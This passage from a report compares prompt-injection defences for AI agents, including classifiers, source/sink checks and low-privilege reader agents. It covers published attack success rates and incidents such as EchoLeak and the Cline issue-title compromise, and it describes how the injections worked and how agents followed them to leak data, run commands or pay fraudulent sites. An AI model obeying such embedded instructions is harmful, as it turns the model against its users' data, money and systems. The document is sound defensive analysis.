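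Anthropic accepts that this design also prevents the second model from checking where the agent found a value. If an assistant with these checks handled the supplier's invoice, the second model could detect that the owner never asked for the firm's correspondence to be forwarded, but it couldn't distinguish a payment to the false account number from the payment the owner requested.

The second model works in two stages to save time. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and then reasons carefully about whatever it has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

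| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where Claude tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

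None of these tests measured how often an injection succeeds from start to finish, and Anthropic gives no miss rate or false positive rate for the probe here. The 0.4% is still encouraging, because it means about one action in 250 is wrongly blocked. The agent can usually find another way, so each mistake does little harm.

### OpenAI's case against "AI firewalling"

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that input scanning fails against the attacks that matter most. Early injections were often blunt orders, but the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was written as a routine follow-up about a company's restructuring, and in testing it worked 50% of the time when the user made a specific request.

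An "AI firewall" is a scanner between the agent and the outside world. According to OpenAI, these scanners don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the scanner often lacks the necessary context. For example, a scanner that reads the restructuring email has no way to check whether the company is restructuring.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the employer's software limits how much any customer can receive. Similarly, OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability the attacker could use to cause harm. For example, a stranger's email is a source, and the ability to send information to an outside address is a sink.

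Safe Url is a defence at the sink that checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, for example inside a web address. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism when its Atlas browser opens a page and when its Deep Research agent runs a search.

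OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses to cooperate. It gives no figures for this claim, for Safe Url or for the scanners it criticises. The tests with adaptive attackers support its view of scanners, but scanners also stopped many copied attacks in those tests. OpenAI objects to relying on scanners alone, which Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also avoid.

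Safe Url has a narrower purpose than a scanner. It could stop the supplier's correspondence from leaking through a link, but it might not stop a payment to the wrong account, since that doesn't have to reveal any secret. When it asks the user whether to proceed, it shows exactly what information would be sent, which is easier to judge than a general warning.

### Reading agents in products

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages and email. Its documentation advises owners to have a separate reader agent summarise untrusted content and pass the summary to the main agent. The reader should have no tools, or only tools that can't change anything. The summary is free text, the weakest of the return channels described earlier.

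The owner has to set up this separation. OpenClaw can start a new session for each incoming Gmail message, which keeps one message from influencing how the agent handles the next. But the session has all the tools and file access of the agent that runs it. OpenClaw also lets any agent send messages to any other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. An owner who creates a reader without changing these settings may separate the two agents' contexts but do little to separate their privileges.

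OpenClaw also puts markers around outside text and removes character sequences that some self-hosted models would mistake for role tags. Its documentation calls the choice of a strong model the "first and cheapest layer" and tells owners to set firm limits on tools to protect anything they couldn't accept losing.

ConductorOne, which makes software for managing access to company systems, builds the separation into its product. Querna's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny employees' access requests. Anyone making a request can write a reason for it, so an attacker could put an injection there.

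A quarantined agent with no access to the company's database and no tool for approving anything reads the reason given for a request. It usually converts the text into a choice from a fixed list, and the privileged agent sees only that choice. If someone writes that a request is critical and demands immediate approval, the quarantined agent can report that the person considers it urgent, but it leaves out the demand. When a fixed choice isn't enough, it returns a cleaned summary instead.

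A fully compromised quarantined agent can still influence a decision through its answer, so Querna's claim that it "has nowhere to go" is true only of its tools. An injection could make the agent choose the wrong category, which might be enough to get a request approved. The summaries are a greater risk because they let free text through. ConductorOne reduces the possible damage by giving each privileged agent a short, fixed list of tools, recording everything it does, and passing failed cases to a person. Querna reports no tests, so the design's success rate is unknown.

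Claude Code can also divide work among subagents, but these are not low-privilege readers, since they can take actions. Auto mode checks each task before it goes to a subagent, because the subagent would otherwise treat the main agent's instruction as if it came from a user, as happens in boundary laundering. When the subagent finishes, the second model reviews everything it did. If something looks wrong, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

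### Anthropic's newest detailed figures

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, reporting how it did in safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives injection results with and without added safeguards. These are the success rates per attempt, with the models reasoning before they answer:

| Test | Tries per scenario | Fable 5.1, without → with safeguards | Opus 5, without → with safeguards |
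|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 2.68% → 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 90.93% → 18.21% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 0.18% → 0.18% |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 2.09% → 0% |

The added safeguard was the probe alone in the coding and screen tests, and the whole of auto mode in the browser test. Anthropic announced the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures are for a slightly older model.

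The probe stopped about four-fifths of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5. But with 200 tries, that attacker still got through at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of 40 against Fable 5.1. The probe hardly reduces the number of scenarios in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

The probe also helps some models much more than others. On Sonnet 5, a smaller model, it lowered the stronger attacker's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the probe may tend to miss the same attacks that fool Sonnet 5.

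The attackers in these tests were only partly adaptive. Shade, attack software made by Gray Swan, ran the coding and screen tests. Gray Swan trained the original coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browser attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them on later models. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1 and its probe directly might do better.

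Anthropic argues that the coding and screen tests are harsher than real attacks, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact situation and risks detection with each attempt. It treats the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. That seems reasonable for most users, although attackers can practise on their own accounts.

### A safeguard that weakened another

Most of the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 resulted from a safeguard that switches to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. The switch happens when a classifier flags a request as possible hacking misuse, and injections aimed at coding agents often set off this classifier.

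In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8 instead. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Based on these figures, roughly nine in ten of the rerouted requests must have led to a successful attack.

The 2,826 failed attacks are good evidence for Fable 5.1, but they aren't a random sample. The classifier had already removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been weaker. The same rerouting made no difference on a benchmark of attacks from public contests, where one of 1,653 runs succeeded on the older model and four of 5,471 succeeded on Fable 5.1.

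Here, a layer meant to prevent one danger passed hostile text to a more vulnerable model. The usual calculation for layered defences leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes that an extra layer can only help. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Figures for OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI has measured injection differently in its system cards. For the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, VentureBeat reported. It also gave a resistance score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a low failure rate for attacks made directly in chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

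Gray Swan's benchmark allows a more direct comparison. Gray Swan chose attacks from its public contests that had worked on several models, and replayed them on others. The attacks were therefore fixed. Anthropic published one set of results in July 2026 with its card for Opus 5, and a second in September, after the benchmark had grown from 28 to 37 scenarios:

| Model | Version of the test | Chance of success within 15 tries |
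|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 43.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | 9.2% |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test scored between 24% and 53%. A single injection attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 in the same test.

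The Claude models clearly did best, but the test conditions differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the injection probes, and tested the other models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. In September, the Claude models also ran with their misuse classifiers on. Anthropic published the results and competes with the other models' makers, although Gray Swan ran the tests and helped build them with two government institutes.

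Both versions of the benchmark test the model alone, so they don't measure the protection that the rest of a product adds. An assistant built on GPT-5.6 might also use Safe Url, and Gemini in Gmail has the five layers that Google describes. These defences could stop a hijacked model from doing harm.

### The 0% for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic reports in its July card that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 129 browser scenarios with ten tries each. Without any safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, spread over 11 scenarios. For Opus 4.8, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.08%.

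A month later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relayed Rehberger's report that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time in small samples.

These results can both be correct, because Anthropic's 0% comes from web browsing in Claude Cowork, an assistant for general computer work, while Rehberger attacked Claude Code. Anthropic's coding tests used the probe without the second check on actions, so they provide no equivalent figure for auto mode in coding. With the probe alone, the stronger attacker succeeded in 18.21% of its attempts on Opus 5.

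Even for browsing, the zero doesn't rule out successful attacks. If new scenarios resembled the 129 in the test, an attack could still succeed within ten tries in as many as 2.3% of them, at 95% confidence. That calculation doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Anthropic called the July test adaptive, but according to its September card, the attacks in the current version were developed against Opus 4.7. If the same was true in July, nobody had revised them to get past auto mode.

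Anthropic also says that an attack must defeat the probe and the second check "independently". The two inspect different things, which makes it harder for one piece of text to get past both. But their failures may still be related, because an attack that makes the agent do something the user plausibly wanted could pass both checks for the same reason.

A small outside test can't establish how often real attacks succeed either, but one repeatable success proves that a weakness exists.

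### Comparing one system card with another

Makers' figures are most useful for comparing the same model in the same test with a safeguard on and off. Anthropic's earlier results for Claude in the Chrome browser are a good example. Anthropic tested each model with an attacker that tried and combined many known techniques:

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
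| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards had barely helped, and an outsider who knew only that the product had safeguards would have had no way to tell.

Comparisons between cards are much less reliable. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% in this test and the later Opus 4.8 had 31.5% in another, but the increase is more likely due to the change of test than to Claude becoming easier to hijack. In the card for Opus 4.8, the older Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7%, so Opus 4.8 did better when both faced the same attacks.

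Opus 5's measured attack success rates also rose between July and September 2026, but the tests had changed. Its rate against the original coding attacker rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, mainly because the September test included requests rerouted to Opus 4.8. Its rate within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and with the misuse classifiers on. Gray Swan also found that models labelled as answering without reasoning in its earlier tests had been free to reason. Anthropic corrected the September results, but some July figures have the wrong label.

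Makers decide what to test and publish, so a good result may reflect an easy test. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the 90.93% that its newer attacker achieved, when it could have reported only the older attacker's result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies to injection tests.

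Figures for how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work are harder to find. Anthropic's injection results in the July and September cards don't include how many harmless pages the probe flags or how many ordinary tasks auto mode prevents. The 0.4% false positive rate covers only the check on actions and comes from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The rate might be very different for an agent that reads strangers' email all day.

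## Incidents and injections found on the public web

Unlike published tests, the flaws that outsiders discover aren't chosen by a product's maker. Two notable cases are a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025 and the 2026 theft of publishing credentials from Cline, an open-source coding tool. Surveys of the web and GitHub have also found thousands of injections, though very few were written to steal anything.

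### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot leak this material. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the victim asked Copilot about a topic mentioned in the email. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed its instructions and sent private information to the attacker's server.

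Copilot had several layers of defence, and the researchers bypassed every one that would have blocked their attack. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Microsoft's injection classifier missed their email because it read like instructions to an employee. Two later defences, meant to stop data from leaving through links and images, also failed. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect.

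Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The company said that the flaw had affected no customers and that it was adding further layers of defence. The repair took five months. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May.

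Aim gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim also wrote, in the Q&A on its *EchoLeak* page, that a company could configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. That setting should have kept the attacker's email away from the model, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about messages from customers or suppliers.

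*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind. It affected a real product but has no known victims. Researchers at Aim found the flaw first and kept it private until Microsoft had fixed it, which limited the damage. The layers of defence may have helped by making the flaw harder to find, since the researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated.

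Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss blamed the design, in which one model processes trusted and untrusted data together. The model that read the attacker's email could also access private files and put images in its answer, a combination Willison had warned against in 2023. A reading agent with access only to the email would have had no files to leak, although a free-text summary could still have carried the attacker's instructions to a model with access to the files.

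In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed another critical flaw that could leak data from Copilot. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes it as "command injection" and says it had already been fixed and had not been exploited. The notice doesn't identify which defences failed, so outsiders can learn little about scanners from it.

### The Cline incident

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025, they added an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort new issues. The agent could run shell commands, and it started work whenever anyone opened an issue.

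The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that a stranger could put instructions for Cline's agent in an issue's title. He reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) on 9 February, removing the agent within half an hour.

The agent could read the project's code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. However, its job shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

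On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, on users' computers. Cline withdrew the altered version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads, taken from a blog by the security vendor grith.ai. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people may have been affected than the headline implies.

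The evidence that the attack started with an issue title is strong but circumstantial. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive. An unknown account had opened it on 28 January, with a title copied from tests that Khan had left publicly visible. Khan had separately noticed suspicious failures in the nightly job from 31 January. The title contained an instruction for the agent to run code, which Bargury couldn't recover. He thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

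The configuration that Khan published had no scanner to check the title before it reached the model. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the planted instruction every time, although attacks on the same model succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's contest. One likely reason is that Cline's software pasted the title directly into the agent's instructions, so no role tag marked it as a stranger's text.

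Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) attributes the final step to an ordinary mistake. When the company replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong one for the command-line program and left the stolen one active. Two things unrelated to injection defences limited the damage. The company did replace the credentials for its main product, a code editor extension with millions of installations, and the intruder chose to install a legitimate program instead of malware.

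Cline said OpenClaw posed no security risk. That seems too generous, since OpenClaw is an agent that can act on its owner's computer and these users hadn't agreed to install it. The company was more candid about the cause, comparing its setup to "giving every GitHub user shell access". It now plans to give any future automation of this kind read-only access and no shell.

### Google's survey of the public web

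Google's Threat Intelligence teams have looked for injections on ordinary web pages. Google's April 2026 study, *AI threats in the wild*, used Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. The researchers counted injections in three steps:

1. Software searched for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Gemini judged the purpose of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
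3. People checked the results.

Most matches in the first step were harmless, because they came from articles and research papers about prompt injection. Some of the real injections were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, while others asked it to add useful context to a summary. Some businesses used injections to try to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

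Google classed two kinds of injection as malicious: attempts to steal data, and attempts to damage the user's computer, for example by deleting all its files. It found few theft attempts, and they were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had already published. Many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the snapshots. The rise is evidence of growing interest among attackers, but it doesn't show how many attacks worked.

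### Thousands of injections, 13 attempts at theft

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then checked the matches by hand, reviewing similar ones in groups. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, or about ten for every million addresses. The injections came from only 285 hosts.

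Two search engines for internet-connected systems supplied another 3,312. The researchers sorted all 15,387 by apparent purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly with requests for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
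| Promoting products, websites or job candidates | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were attempts to steal data. Nine were meant to make the model reveal its developer's instructions, and four to make it reveal other secrets. The disruption category also includes 157 attempts to make an agent run commands, some of them destructive. Site owners had placed most of the injections on their own sites, often to deter software that collects text for AI companies.

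These surveys find injections much as a simple scanner does, so they miss the same attacks. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, so a search for familiar phrases would probably have missed it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections openly tried to replace the model's task, and suggest that defenders look for this pattern first. But many of their search phrases described that pattern, so the 99% partly reflects how they searched.

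### Hidden instructions on GitHub

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) avoided this problem by searching for hidden text instead of particular wording. They examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, mostly from the year to September 2026. Language models sorted the hidden text, and people reviewed everything left after standard templates were removed.

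Of the 2,281 confirmed pieces of hidden text meant for AI agents, two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks. Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that the project's maintainers ran, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that the attacker had studied the project first. The targets included projects belonging to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

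The classification results show how hard it is to scan for attacks when they are rare. Human reviewers checked 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks, and only 32 were real. About 97% of these labels were therefore false positives, even though an earlier model had already flagged the text. The language model put the other 11 real attacks that reviewers found in a less serious category.

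Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline on five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When they removed the hidden comments, none of the attacks worked. Developers can easily do the same, but the test was biased towards this defence because the researchers had collected only hidden attacks. It wouldn't have protected Cline, where the instructions were in a visible title.

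### Web pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two sets of fraudulent websites aimed partly at AI agents. One set included a fake manual for a programming library, with hidden instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and included instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the official one.

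Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports tests of both on 26 models. Four models paid for the licence: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used no real money, and Zscaler had deliberately given the agent no spending limit. Two models mistook the fake DeBank site for a real one under some conditions, but no model did when it could also see the official site.

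The websites and the attempt to take money were real, but Zscaler measured what it calls "measurable real-world impact" in its own sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reported that none matched the small amount the page requested. The page showed people the same payment options, so a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an agent sent it.

At least one public record soon reported the attempt as a success. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that agents made unauthorised payments and that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report contains no confirmed case of either, but anyone counting successful attacks from the database would include this one.

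### Why reported cases are a biased sample

Incident reports make scanners look worse than they are, because blocked attacks rarely become news. Microsoft's classifier might have blocked thousands of injections before EchoLeak got past it. Nobody can calculate the classifier's miss rate from EchoLeak alone without knowing how many attacks it blocked.

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. The EchoLeak email could make Copilot omit the email from its list of sources, which would have made the leak harder for the victim to trace. At Cline, the thief apparently held a working credential for weeks. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid credentials, and Khan passed this on to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had cancelled all the old credentials and found no unauthorised releases. It discovered its mistake only after someone used the credential in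 public.

Web surveys miss different attacks. They don't cover private email, which is how an attacker would reach the supplier's customer in the earlier example. A hostile website can also show its injection only to AI agents and send a harmless page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl.

Many of the people who publish this evidence also sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to overstate the threat. Aim offered its own protection against flaws like EchoLeak, and Zscaler ends its report with the name under which its product detects these websites. The makers of affected products have a reason to play the threat down. In its public statement, Microsoft said that no customers were affected but didn't explain how it had checked. The GitHub archive that Bargury used is valuable partly because neither Cline nor the attacker could edit it.

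### No incident tests a reading agent

None of these cases shows how a separate, low-privilege reading agent performs under a real attack. Copilot read the hostile email while it had access to private data, and Cline's agent read the issue title while it had access to a shell. A reading agent might have limited the damage in both cases, but that is an inference from its design.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had observed of injection being used to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements. The reviewer resembles a reading agent because it reads untrusted text and returns a verdict. An attacker who only wants a false approval doesn't need the reviewer to be able to do anything else.

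Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections from the web on models without tools. They chose 100 injections, gave 13 models the pages containing them in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when they kept an outline of its structure, probably because the outline helped models detect that the text was hidden. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it.

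These results suggest that a reading agent would ignore most of the crude injections now on the web, and that developers should be careful about stripping a page to plain text before the agent reads it. But the experiment had no privileged agent to receive the summaries, so it couldn't test whether a hijacked summary would lead to a harmful action. The lack of reported failures could equally mean that reading agents work well or that too few products use them to attract attackers.
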